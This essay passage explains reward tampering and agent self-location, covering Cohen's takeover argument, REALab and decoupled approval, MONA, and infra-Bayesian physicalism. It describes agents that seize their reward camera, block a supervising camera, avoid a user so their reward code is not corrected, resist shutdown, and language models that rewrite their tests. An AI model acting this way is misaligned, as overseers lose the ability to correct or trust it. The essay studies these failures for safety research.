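Ring and Orseau conclude that an agent with a delusion box would not necessarily be harmless if the environment could change its program. In their simplest case, the reinforcement learner either keeps its program or becomes a "simpleton" that always sets the box's output to 0. As long as the original program runs, the agent can give itself a reward of 1. Getting the maximum reward therefore amounts to keeping its program intact, so the best reinforcement learner acts exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

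It is also well equipped to do so, because it has to falsify only the reward and still receives accurate information about everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them to threats, so they might first seek safety, for example by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. A warehouse robot that had overwritten its register, if it were as capable as these agents, would keep watching for a technician bringing a new chip.

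### The box that displays a number

Ring and Orseau stipulate that their reinforcement learner values the signal it receives. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an advanced agent would pursue the signal even if its designers wanted the signal to inform it about something else. Two of them explain the paper's central example in an article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera sees.

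The agent has to work out where its rewards come from, and two theories fit everything it has experienced. Its reward could be the number the box shows or the number the camera reads. These are always equal in ordinary operation, so the agent can find out which theory is right only by making them differ, for example by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera.

| | Box shows | Camera sees | Reward if the box counts | Reward if the camera counts | Reward received |
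|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper with a 1 on it | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

After this test, the theory about the box no longer fits the agent's history. The agent then works to keep a 1 in front of the camera, whatever the state of the world.

The test can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the camera theory is unlikely. Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left and gives up one step's reward of 0.6 to run the test. If the camera theory is true, the agent gains an extra 0.4 on each of the other 999 steps, or about 400. So it should run the test if it thinks the theory's probability is above 0.6/400, or 0.15 percent. With ten steps left, the possible gain is only 3.6, and the probability has to be above 17 percent.

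The full argument rests on six assumptions. In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen gives odds that each one fails. The odds are for agents advanced enough to take over the world, built by people who make no effort to avoid the assumptions. He deliberately errs on the optimistic side, so he thinks each assumption is less likely to fail than the odds he gives.

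| Assumption | In the example | Cohen's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | it thinks of both theories | 10% that this fails for at least 5% of agents |
| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts accordingly | it considers a test | 40% that this fails for at least 40% |
| 3. It has no strong built-in bias against the theory about the physical signal | it takes the camera theory seriously | 25% that this fails for at least 35% |
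| 4. A test is possible and cheap | paper costs little | 30% that this fails for at least 30% |
| 5. If no theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | it can gain lasting control of the camera | 15% that this fails for at least 10% |
| 6. An advanced agent can beat a weaker one wherever winning is possible | people can't take the camera back | 5% that this fails for at least 1% |

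The third assumption is directly relevant to registers, and Cohen concedes that it probably fails for an agent that has only seen chessboards. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is a much simpler theory for that agent than one involving the Earth, a computer that simulates chess and a memory cell that records who won. He expects this bias to disappear in agents that do economically useful work in the real world, especially if they start with a pretrained model that already describes computers.

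He also says how designers could make some of the assumptions false. A very cautious agent might not meet the second, because it would decline to test unfamiliar things. A short planning horizon undermines the fourth, as the ten-step case suggests. To avoid the fifth, designers could shut the agent and a human operator in a sealed room until the episode ends, so that nothing the agent does outside can affect its reward in time. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes the incentive that such designs must remove, which is the agent's incentive to gain arbitrary power to control its own reward.

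If all six assumptions hold, the agent would compete with humanity for all the energy on Earth to build defenses around its camera. There is always some chance that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person will damage the camera, and using more energy can always reduce that chance.

The first part of the argument is hard to dispute. If two numbers have always been equal, past data can't show which one the reward follows, just as Cai's colors couldn't separate two sets of physics. The later steps depend far more on how capable the agent is. A warehouse robot might well learn to hold paper in front of a camera, but assumptions 5 and 6 don't hold for it, and a technician can take the paper away. The middle of the argument also has a gap, because the agent can learn from the test what causes the reward, but this determines what it will do only if it wants reward.

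### Does training produce an agent that wants reward?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes that premise in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). In ordinary reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. This process does not require the resulting agent to represent reward, let alone want it. Suppose 0417 earns reward for thousands of deliveries and never opens its casing. The updates make delivering more likely, but they don't reinforce overwriting the memory location, however large the reward for that would have been, because the robot never did it. The robot may end up wanting parcels on shelves, or it may have nothing that counts as a want.

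Cohen answers critics who hold this view with a thought experiment in which an agent has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty times each. The agent can't do well unless it uses the early rewards to learn what earns reward in that game and then does more of it. Cohen thinks this amounts to deliberately pursuing reward, and that an agent that has found the strategy useful in new games will try it elsewhere. His critics replied that people approach a new game with expectations about what counts as success, and adjust them as they play. Cohen sees no difference between doing that and pursuing reward when reward is the measure of success.

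The critics also observe that the human brain learns partly by reinforcement, yet most people don't devote their lives to stimulating their own reward circuitry. Cohen replies that this would matter only if people learned all their goals from reinforcement, which he thinks is plainly false. His example is that people feel attracted to others before they have any sexual experience. The critics doubt that genes could point to the concept involved, since it probably won't form at a predictable place in the brain. Cohen admits that he can't explain how genes do this, but insists that they do.

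Cohen is probably right that an agent has to model the sources of reward to master unfamiliar tasks quickly, but his games don't show which source it will care about. An agent that has learned to look for "what counts as winning here" could pursue a high score within the rules and ignore the memory cell that stores it. The outcome presumably depends on the training. If honest play and tampering never led to different rewards during training, the agent had no reason to prefer one to the other, and its preference will depend on which is easier for its network to represent.

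Turner's objection does not apply to an agent whose designers have hard-coded the register into its goal. If the planning software contains the instruction "choose the plan with the highest predicted number in 0x10", the robot doesn't have to learn to seek a high number during training.

An agent can also come to value an intermediate link in the chain of events that produces its reward. In *Reward Button Alignment* (2025), Steven Byrnes considers a reward function wired to a physical button. He expects that such an agent would generally come to want the button pressed, much as a few doses of an addictive drug make a person want more. People could then offer to press it in return for useful work. But Byrnes considers this a terrible plan in the long run, because a sufficiently capable agent would try to seize the button and keep people from interfering. Such an agent might have no reason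 to edit its register directly, since that wouldn't press the button. To predict what it will tamper with, its designers would have to know which link it came to value.

### Judging tomorrow by today's reward code

If the designers write the planning software themselves, they can choose a different goal. Instead of predicting what the register will contain, the robot can predict what will happen and score it with the reward code it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel Machine. Written out for an agent that plans at step *k*, the change is small:

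$$\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

$S_t$ is the state of the world at step *t*, $\Theta_t$ is the reward code in force at that step, and *R* is the reward that the code assigns. The second sum uses the code from step *k* to score every later state. If the robot replaces the code tomorrow, the plan is still scored by today's code, which assigns no reward to an empty shelf.

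The next table applies this to the ten-step problem and adds one option. The robot can spend three steps connecting the camera to a video that shows five parcels arriving at every step.

| Plan | Total in the register | Score by today's code, applied to predicted pictures | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Overwrite the register | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Show the camera a video | 35 | 35 | 0 |

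A robot that maximizes the register's value will overwrite the register. If it instead scores outcomes with its current reward code, it has no incentive to do that, but it still chooses the video, because the code takes only pictures as input and gives a fake delivery the same score as a real one. Current-reward-function optimization therefore removes the incentive to tamper with the code or the register, but not the incentive to tamper with the inputs.

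Everitt and colleagues use a grid of rocks and diamonds to show a complication even in the part that it solves. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward code mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the code. The agent can also step on tiles that change what the code rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner uses these tiles to make the code reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both.

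An agent that judges outcomes by its current reward code avoids the special tiles. If it also foresees that a correction by the user would change its later choices, it avoids the user too, which protects its code from improvement, and it goes on collecting rocks. An agent that instead plans as if its current code would govern all its future actions has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds. Designers have to decide whether they are more worried about accidental changes to the code or about an agent that resists deliberate ones.

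Everitt and colleagues derive these results from several assumptions. The reward code must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, the agent may want to rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate, as in the game where Omega inspected Rob's registers. For the agent that foresees its later choices, the code must also carry no information about how the world will change. Finally, the code must evaluate the state of the world, not its own future wording.

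Another approach lets the agent expect corrections without steering them. The agent pursues whatever the reward code would have come to reward if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. In the grid, it predicts that the user would then have made the code reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. However, the agent may ignore a genuine correction that the user wouldn't have made under the harmless policy.

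Input tampering needs a separate remedy. In a second grid, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the reward code counts them as diamonds. Reward code with access to the agent's complete history could give reward only if the agent moved up, moved right and stopped, which is the best route without tampering. This code would never reward a fake diamond, but the programmer would have to solve the task before writing it.

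Hibbard's more practical proposal is to score the agent's beliefs instead of its pictures. An agent that remembers taping a diamond to its lens doesn't believe there is a diamond in front of it. But the reward code must be able to read the beliefs correctly, and retraining the model can break that code. Everitt and colleagues imagine a model that stores 90 percent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1). If retraining produces a model that stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), the old code will reward the opposite behavior.

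Cohen is unimpressed by both parts. He calls tampering with a known reward code a "phantom" problem for agents that plan with a model, because a designer can leave the code out of what the agent models as changeable. He considers input tampering the real danger, and says that the proposed cure requires a correct world-model written by hand. Everitt and colleagues claim only that beliefs are interpretable in principle if the agent doesn't alter its predictive model, and that observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is complete. On their account, a designer can avoid writing the whole model by hand, but someone still has to find where it represents the parcels. The search for diamonds in a learned model shows how hard that can be.

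### Feedback made of blocks

Most reinforcement learning experiments can't show any of this, because the simulator delivers the reward through a channel that the agent can't touch. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a 3D simulator, built at DeepMind, in which all feedback passes through registers made of physical objects that the agent can push around. The main type of register consists of two blocks and stores a number as the distance between them along one axis.

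Suppose the base block is at position 2 and the offset block is at 3, so the register reads 1. If the agent moves the offset block to 12, the register reads 10, but only until the system next writes a value and moves the block back. Moving the base block has a lasting effect, because the system always places the offset block relative to the base block's original position, while the reading depends on the base block's current position. If the agent moves the base block to −7, a true reward of 1 still puts the offset block at 3, but the register now reads 10, and every later reading will also be 9 too high.

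In REALab, researchers use the true reward, such as apples collected, only for evaluation, and the agent never receives it directly. Kumar and colleagues intend the blocks to represent more than memory chips. In a digital assistant that learns from its user's ratings, the user is in effect the register. The assistant could raise its ratings by getting the user hooked on games, which would make the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy.

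*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used REALab to test a remedy. A supervisor scores actions by how desirable they are, including their later consequences. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, and the score makes only the scored action more or less likely.

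Suppose the agent can either deliver, which has an approval score of 1, or push the block, which has a score of 0 but adds 9 to the register's value. At the start, it chooses each action half the time.

| | Feedback on "deliver" | Feedback on "push the block" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning: the agent asks about what it does | 1 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Decoupled: it asks about an independent draw | 1 + (½ × 9) = 5.5 | 0 + (½ × 9) = 4.5 |

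Under ordinary learning, pushing the block looks better than delivering by 8. With decoupling, tampering raises the scores of both actions equally, so delivering keeps its true advantage of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that for one common learning method, tampering doesn't change the average update as long as it adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about.

In the experiments, the standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled agents avoided tampering and still performed well on the task. This did not require the supervisor to recognize tampering. But the experiments used an artificial approval signal that was right about long-term consequences, which a human supervisor often won't be. One of the two algorithms also needed a correction for how often it asked about each action. Without it, the agent could still converge on tampering.

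The register from the ten-step problem also violates the assumption about equal amounts, because overwriting sets the reading to 10 instead of adding to it. If the overwriting lasts only for the current step, feedback on delivering averages (½ × 1) + (½ × 10) = 5.5, and feedback on overwriting averages (½ × 0) + (½ × 10) = 5. Delivering still averages more, but the difference is half as large as before. If the overwriting is permanent, the feedback is always 10 from then on, so the agent can't learn anything.

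### What recent models do to their tests

*MONA* (2025) includes a small grid world in which an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can use a box to block the camera and then push all the boxes in. With two boxes, this raises the measured reward from 1 to 2 but lowers the intended reward from 1 to 0. The measured reward still counts boxes correctly, so the agent has disabled its supervision without altering its register. *MONA* proposes to prevent such plans by having the agent optimize only one step ahead and using an overseer's approval to account for later consequences.

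Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have reported that some language models, which are much larger systems, tamper with programming tasks. The reports describe models rewriting the tests that check their code, altering the clock that times it, or searching the computer for the expected answer. These models act on the process that scores them, sometimes after being told not to, and they do so without a specially built setup such as movable blocks.

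A language model that edits tests to make them pass doesn't necessarily value a register. In typical training, the model doesn't observe its reward. Another program uses the reward to adjust the model's weights after the run is over. Once the model is in use, there is often no reward, and a model that cared only about reward would then have no motive to edit a customer's tests unless it believed it was still in training. A model might also edit the tests because it wants them to pass, because it wants to please whoever reads the results, or out of a habit it learned because it worked in training.

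To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to make the model choose between them, as the piece of paper did for the box and the camera. For example, the model could make the visible tests pass or raise a number that it has good reason to think will determine its next update, but not both. If it repeatedly chose the number, that would be much better evidence of an interest in reward. The sabotage that Meinke counts as mild evidence of this interest goes somewhat beyond editing tests, but a model that only wanted to keep reward hacking might have done the same.

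## Can a belief, or a description of the agent's program, replace the fixed pointer?

Letting a robot revise its self-pointer wouldn't stop it from overwriting its reward register, because that problem comes from its goal. But many of the failures after copying, repairs and changes in physics happened because the agent was certain of something about itself that was no longer true. A robot that believed, but wasn't certain, that it was unit 0417 could revise that belief. Designers could also have the self-pointer refer to whatever runs the agent's program, instead of to a particular machine.

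### The argument against bridge axioms

Bensinger's objection to bridge axioms in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, written out in full, has four steps:

1. The designers aren't certain how the agent's data arise from the physical world. They may trust quantum field theory, for example, but not so completely that no evidence could change their minds.
2. Making the agent more stubborn doesn't give it knowledge that its designers lack.
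3. The agent's hardware may change, so a rule that was true at the start can become false.
4. The agent therefore needs bridge rules that it can test and revise.

The claim about uncertainty is strong when the rule concerns physics, but much weaker when it concerns a cable that an engineer can inspect. Bensinger points out that Aristotle thought the brain was an organ for cooling the blood. People learned otherwise by opening the heads of people who looked like them, studying the brains under microscopes, and concluding that their own brains did their thinking. A bridge axiom written in Aristotle's day would have linked thoughts to the wrong organ.

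The claim about stubbornness is correct, but it concerns what the agent knows, and designers also care about how the agent behaves. They may want a program that never reconsiders which wheel port 3 drives, even though it will occasionally be wrong, because tests of such a program better predict what it will do next year.

Changing hardware is a problem mainly for absolute pointers, since relative ones such as "the register I read from" still work after most repairs. So the argument applies only to fixed rules that make a claim about the world that could be false, such as "I am unit 0417".

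### What evidence does to 0.99 and to 1

Suppose a program starts out 99 percent confident that it is running in unit A and gives unit B the remaining 1 percent. It then runs three independent tests, such as turning a wheel, looking for a landmark and weighing its chassis. Each result is ten times as likely if the program is in B, so together they favor B by 1,000 to 1. By Bayes' rule, its confidence that it is in A becomes

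(0.99 × 1) / (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000) = 0.99 / 10.99 ≈ 0.09.

If the program starts with a probability of 1, the same rule gives

(1 × 1) / (1 × 1 + 0 × 1,000) = 1.

| | Starts at 0.99 | Starts at 0.999999 | Starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one test | 0.91 | 0.99999 | 1 |
| After two tests | 0.50 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| After three tests | 0.09 | 0.999 | 1 |

The program that starts at 0.999999 has barely lowered its probability, but three more results like these would bring it to about 50 percent. The program that starts at 1 will stay at 1 after any number of tests. Designers who are almost sure can therefore express their confidence with a number very close to 1 instead of an axiom.

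An updatable pointer can also go wrong when the evidence is misleading. Suppose a company owns 10,000 robots, and its installers have put the wrong program in 100 of them. The tests point to the other unit in all 100, and by chance in one of every thousand correctly programmed robots. About 110 robots will get such results, and about 10 of them will wrongly conclude that they are in the other unit. If the pointer were an axiom instead, the 100 robots with the wrong program would stay wrong about which unit they are in.

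This comparison assumes that misleading results are accidents. An attacker who can send unit B's camera pictures to unit A can produce misleading results at will. Two faked tests would bring a program that starts with 0.99 confidence down to even odds, and six would do the same to one that starts with 0.999999. An axiom would resist the attack, as it would in Elga's brain race.

### A prior over bridges

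With two robots, the designers can write down starting probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. But an agent that is also working out physics needs a starting probability for every rule that might link its data to the world. In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger says designers would have to hope that the agent quickly corrects a mistaken bridge.

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel explain why the correction might be slow. The usual approach gives shorter hypotheses more weight, but a rule that locates one computer in the universe and translates quantum fields into camera pixels may take longer to write down than the laws of physics. An ideal predictor makes only about a thousand bits' worth of bad predictions while learning a thousand-bit rule. A practical learner may do far worse. In their example, an agent has to guess a password and gets no credit for a partly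 correct guess. A four-digit password can take 10,000 tries and an eight-digit one 100 million, although the second is only twice as long.

Hypotheses written around the agent's own data also make strange exceptions too easy to state. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, so that every pixel goes black. "The laws of physics change when all my pixels are black" is a short addition to a hypothesis about pixels. Stating the same exception in terms of particles would require specifying which particles make up the camera and what it means for them to register black. An agent that uses hypotheses about pixels may therefore be seriously unsure what will happen while the towel covers the camera.

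A preference for short bridges also makes Christiano's worry about distant simulators more serious. In her AXRP interview, Kosoy supposes that the simulators record the agent's data somewhere easy to describe in their physics. If this makes the simulation hypothesis 100 bits shorter than the true one, the agent will favor the simulation hypothesis by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰). The simulators could then control what the agent expects to happen and trick it into doing something irreversible. The scenario is speculative, but it shows that a badly chosen prior can mislead an agent even when all its evidence is genuine.

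### Which events count as "my action"?

An agent also needs to locate itself when it makes a choice. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, while evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld pointed out that an agent using either theory needs to know which physical events count as its own actions. To test a model of the world against its observations, the agent checks whether the modelled world contains the agent making those observations. It can rule out a world that contains only rocks, but a world that contains something similar to the agent is harder to judge.

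Suppose two similar agents who want to increase the same total payoff sit in separate rooms, each with a button. The total goes up by 1 if agent 1 presses and down by 50 if agent 2 does. You know that agent 1 is an instance of you, but is agent 2 also one?

If agent 2 is an instance of you, you could be in either room, and neither causal nor evidential decision theory recommends pressing. If it isn't, causal decision theory recommends pressing because your action adds 1. Evidential decision theory still recommends against pressing if the two agents' choices are closely correlated, because your pressing would be a sign that agent 2 is pressing too.

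In a second version, only one of the agents exists, and you don't know which. If both would count as you and each possibility is equally likely, the expected value of pressing is (1 − 50)/2 = −24.5. If only agent 1 would count as you, you can infer from your existence that you are agent 1, and pressing is the better choice under both theories.

| | The other agent counts as you | The other agent doesn't count as you |
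|---|---|---|
| Both exist, causal theory | don't press | press |
| Both exist, evidential theory | don't press | don't press |
| Only one exists, causal theory | don't press | press |
| Only one exists, evidential theory | don't press | press |

The rooms, buttons and payoffs are the same in both columns. The columns differ only in whether "similar" is similar enough, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure that. Oesterheld suspects there is no objective fact about whether a physical process implements a given algorithm.

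He considers a practical rule under which a process runs a program to the extent that its results match the program's output. But merge sort and insertion sort always produce the same sorted list in different ways. Merge sort splits the list, sorts the pieces and combines them, while insertion sort puts one item at a time in its place. Someone who only wants the sorted list can treat them as the same program, but that may not work for someone who cares about what happens inside the process.

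### Choosing for every copy at once

Updateless decision theory is the only approach Bensinger knows of that might not need bridge hypotheses. An updateless agent picks a single policy for all runs of its program, so it doesn't have to work out which machine it is.

This works because facts about mathematics have consequences for machines. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no computer searching for positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* greater than 2, that satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* will ever find any. We can predict this without knowing where the computers are. Similarly, if a program outputs "drive" when it receives a certain picture, every working machine that runs the program on that picture will drive.

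Each of the two robots that shared a map at the start can now act without knowing which of the two it is. Suppose the reward is 1 for driving toward the parcel and −3 for driving into the wall.

| Policy | 0417 sees a parcel | 0418 sees a wall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| always drive | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| never drive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| drive only toward a parcel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| drive only toward a wall | 0 | −3 | −3 |

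The program chooses to drive only toward a parcel, and it never has to work out that it controls unit 0417. In the case with ten copies and a button, it would reach the designer's conclusion and not press the button.

Supporters of the theory also have a reply to the anvil problem. An updateless agent considers what would happen if its program output the command to drop the anvil. It can foresee that the anvil would destroy the machine that carries out its later commands, and that it would then lose most of its influence on the world. Unless it has very strange goals, it will choose something else.

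To do any of this, the agent has to recognize which parts of a world depend on its program's output. In the online exchange about new sensors, the critic said this problem was unsolved. The defender replied that it is the same problem as deciding whether a particular computer really is searching for counterexamples to Fermat's theorem, a problem any generally intelligent system has to be able to solve. The critic answered that reducing one unsolved problem to another doesn't solve it. The reduction is still useful because it would leave researchers with one problem to solve instead of two, but designers can't yet build anything from it.

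Oesterheld suggests a way to avoid looking for the agent. The agent pretends to be an extra, nonphysical copy of itself that exists in every possible world, and chooses according to how its choice correlates with events in those worlds. But it can then no longer use its own existence as evidence. In the version where only one of the two agents exists, it would never press the button, even if the world with the −50 button obviously contained nothing that ran its program.

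Kosoy and Appel have a different objection to the simplest form of updateless reasoning. It makes the agent responsible for every run of its program, including runs that someone starts with false memories. Suppose 0417 remembers finding aisle 4 blocked. Someone could start the same program with that memory in a warehouse where aisle 4 is clear, so the agent would have to choose a response that suits both cases. If any memory might be false, the agent can't rely on experience, and nobody can prove that it will learn.

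### Finding a program in the physical world

Infra-Bayesian physicalism also identifies the agent by its program, but it gives a mathematical test for whether a world runs that program. The theory uses sets of probabilities instead of single ones, much as Weatherson did for Dr. Evil, and judges each option by the worst case in the set. Suppose the chance that an aisle is clear is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the agent gains 10 by entering if it is clear and loses 5 if it isn't. The worst case is a 0.4 chance, so entering has an expected value of at least 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1.

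A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about physics and about the outputs of programs. Φ is the set of possible states of the world, and each hypothesis can use its own kind of state, such as tiles, atoms or fields. Kosoy and Appel call a list that gives an output for every program a computational universe, and Γ is the set of all such lists. The agent is uncertain which list is correct because it hasn't run every program.

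Suppose there are only two programs, P and Q, and each outputs 0 or 1. The four possible lists of their outputs, with P's written first, are 00, 01, 10 and 11. According to one hypothesis, a screen in the warehouse shows P's output, and nothing in the warehouse depends on Q. If the screen shows a 1, the physical world is compatible with the lists 10 and 11. The set {10, 11} therefore represents what can be learned about the programs from the physical world, which is that P outputs 1.

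The bridge transform is the mathematical operation that adds such sets to a hypothesis:

$$\text{belief about } \Gamma \times \Phi \;\longrightarrow\; \text{belief about } \Gamma \times 2^{\Gamma} \times \Phi$$

Here $2^{\Gamma}$ is the collection of all subsets of Γ, including {10, 11}. Kosoy explains in her AXRP interview that the idea behind the transform is that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program given a different output.

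The answer can be a matter of degree. Suppose a lamp is off with probability 0.9 if P outputs 0, and with probability 0.3 if P outputs 1. Whatever P outputs, the lamp has at least a 0.3 probability of being off and at least a 0.1 probability of being on. These add up to 0.4, so the transform gives at most a 40 percent chance that the world doesn't run P.

The test requires the agent to be uncertain about P's output in a way that no single probability captures. If a hypothesis uses single probabilities throughout, the transform fails, and nearly every program counts as running.

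The agent finds itself by applying the test to its own source code, which a program can obtain by a standard programming trick. The code takes a history of past actions and observations and returns the next action. In Kosoy's example, the agent checks whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers two cases, one in which its code responds to a red room by raising the left arm and one in which it raises the right. If the physical world differs between the two cases, some part of that world is running the code with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. This check doesn't require anyone to specify which machine or camera belongs to the agent.

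For each policy, the agent then supposes that its code follows that policy and works out the worst expected loss (a number that is higher for worse outcomes). It chooses the policy for which this loss is lowest. To deal with false memories, Kosoy and Appel hold the agent responsible for an action only if the world really ran the whole history leading up to it, from the beginning. If someone starts the program with invented memories, the agent treats what that run does as outside its control. They call this definition tentative.

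Since each hypothesis can describe physics in its own terms, the self-pointer doesn't need to be translated when the agent switches from a model based on tiles to one based on atoms. The original theory assumes classical physical states, but *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the bridge transform to a toy quantum world to work out which copies of an agent exist there after different observations.

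Kosoy and Appel proved many of the transform's basic mathematical properties. They expect an agent without long bridge rules to learn faster, but they hadn't proved this when they published the theory.

### What counts as running a program?

Without a definition of this kind, a simplicity prior may count against identifying the agent by its program. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (2025), where "SI" stands for Solomonoff induction, makes a related argument about consciousness, in which an agent's model of the world has three parts: the laws of physics, a rule for reading experiences off a region of space and time, and a pointer to the region where the agent is.

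A rule that derives experiences from something physical, such as an electromagnetic field, could be fairly short. A rule that derives them from a computation may first have to describe how electrical parts form logic gates, how gates carry out machine code, and how machine code carries out a program in another language, and each layer makes the rule longer. If the same reasoning applies to self-pointers, an agent that prefers short hypotheses should identify itself with a piece of matter before a program.

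The essay doesn't fully accept the argument, and suggests that there is probably a short general definition of what it is to implement a computation. But it concedes that finding one is an unsolved technical problem, and that the claim about length is hard to deny without one.

A commenter on the essay asks what would happen if the agent kept moving to new kinds of hardware. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each kind needs its own 300-bit physical rule, while a single 1,000-bit rule about programs covers them all. Once there are four kinds, the rule about programs is shorter than the physical rules combined. The commenter isn't sure the objection works, because the physical rules might share a common part that the agent would have to describe only once.

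Kosoy and Appel's agent avoids some of this burden because it starts with its source code and doesn't have to learn a separate bridge for each chip. Their counterfactual test also avoids an old puzzle about interpretation. An electronic gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage stands for 1, but "or" if it stands for 0. Under the test, a wire carries information about a program's output if the wire's voltage depends on that output, whichever reading is used.

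The test can count more things as running the program than a designer might expect. Suppose an engineer works out on paper what 0417's program will do next and writes the answer on a notice board. The board would look different if the program's output were different, so the warehouse would count as running that step of the program even if the robot were switched off.

The test may also help with bug fixes, which were a problem for a pointer to one exact program. If the agent knows that the old and corrected versions give the same output for a certain input, a machine that runs the corrected version on that input also reveals the old version's output, so it should count as running both. The test distinguishes the versions only on inputs where the correction changes the output, or where the agent doesn't know whether it does.

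Because of this dependence on what the agent knows, two agents with different knowledge could disagree about which programs are running. If a hypothesis already states a program's output, the transform treats the physical world as revealing that output, even if no computer has run the program. Kosoy and Appel suggest that once an agent has learned the output, its knowledge is part of the physical world, and another agent that knows about it should agree that the world contains this information. They leave the question open, so their definition doesn't fully answer Oesterheld's doubt.

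### Which copies does the agent care about?

An updateless agent can maximize the total across its copies, the average, or the payoff of one particular robot, as long as its designers can describe the goal. Infra-Bayesian physicalism allows fewer goals, partly because it doesn't separately count copies with the same history, though it does count copies that have seen different things. In her AXRP interview, Kosoy asks whether two servers in the same room are two copies, and whether one computer that performs every calculation twice to catch errors is also two. She doesn't think there is a clear boundary, or that using thicker wires should create more agents.

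The theory also requires goals to be monotonic, which means that an agent can never prefer that a program not run. This is because any description of the world might leave out smaller structures that run additional programs, so the bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't. Since the agent judges policies by the worst case, it must assume that any program it dislikes might be running whatever it does.

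For a selfish agent, death must then be the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes a selfish agent harder to shut down. In the selfish goal they define, the agent's loss is the lowest loss among its copies. If two copies have losses of 2 and 7, the agent's loss is 2. Adding a copy with a loss of 9 leaves it at 2, and adding one with a loss of 1 lowers it to 1.

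In Wei Dai's example, a copy can take 1 unit of pleasure for itself or give 2 to the other. An agent with this goal prefers giving, both before and after the copying, because the best-off copy gets 2 units if the chooser gives and only 1 if it takes. But the agent would also prefer 10 units for one copy and nothing for the other over 9 units for each. Kosoy and Appel call their selfish goal somewhat arbitrary, but any replacement within the original theory would still have to be monotonic.

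Unselfish goals have the same restriction. If one program amounts to a person enjoying life and another to a person suffering, the agent can't want the first to run and the second not to. Kosoy and Appel call this "an odd state of affairs" and consider several responses: people may not reason as pure physicalists, something may be wrong with the theory, or perhaps one should accept the result. They argue that the restriction would rarely cause an AI that had learned its user's goals to do much harm, since the AI would go wrong mainly when choosing between the destruction of everything and something even worse.

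*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity* attributes the odd result to the worst-case rule. The world might contain hidden suffering, but it might equally contain hidden people eating ice cream. Someone who sees no reason to expect more of one than the other can let them cancel out and still try to prevent the suffering in front of them. A worst-case reasoner assumes that the hidden detail is full of torture and contains no ice cream. This is a good explanation, but the worst-case rule is central to the theory, so removing it would mean rebuilding much of the theory.

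*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) instead presents new definitions that remove the requirement. One approach lets a hypothesis include beliefs about which programs run, subject to consistency conditions. For example, if P's output determines whether Q runs, P must run too. The problem with goals may therefore come from the original version rather than from program reference in general.

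Another consequence of the theory is that a simulation is as good as the thing it simulates, because goals concern programs and their outputs. Kosoy accepts this for an agent that wants paperclips. A warehouse robot with such a goal might simulate a delivery instead of making one if the simulation took fewer resources.

### What do the alternatives still hard-code?

None of these approaches lets the agent work out everything about itself from evidence. The table lists what their designers still have to supply.

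| Approach | What the agent doesn't need to be told | What the designers still fix |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge hypotheses | which machine it is, which sensor produces its data | which internal records count as data, the prior over bridges |
| Updateless decision theory | which copy it is | possible inputs and outputs, the worlds it considers and their weights, the goal |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | where its program runs, which kind of physics is correct | its source code, possible actions and observations, the prior, the loss function |
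| Self-predicting agents | which actions it will take | how to read a string of bits as its actions and percepts |

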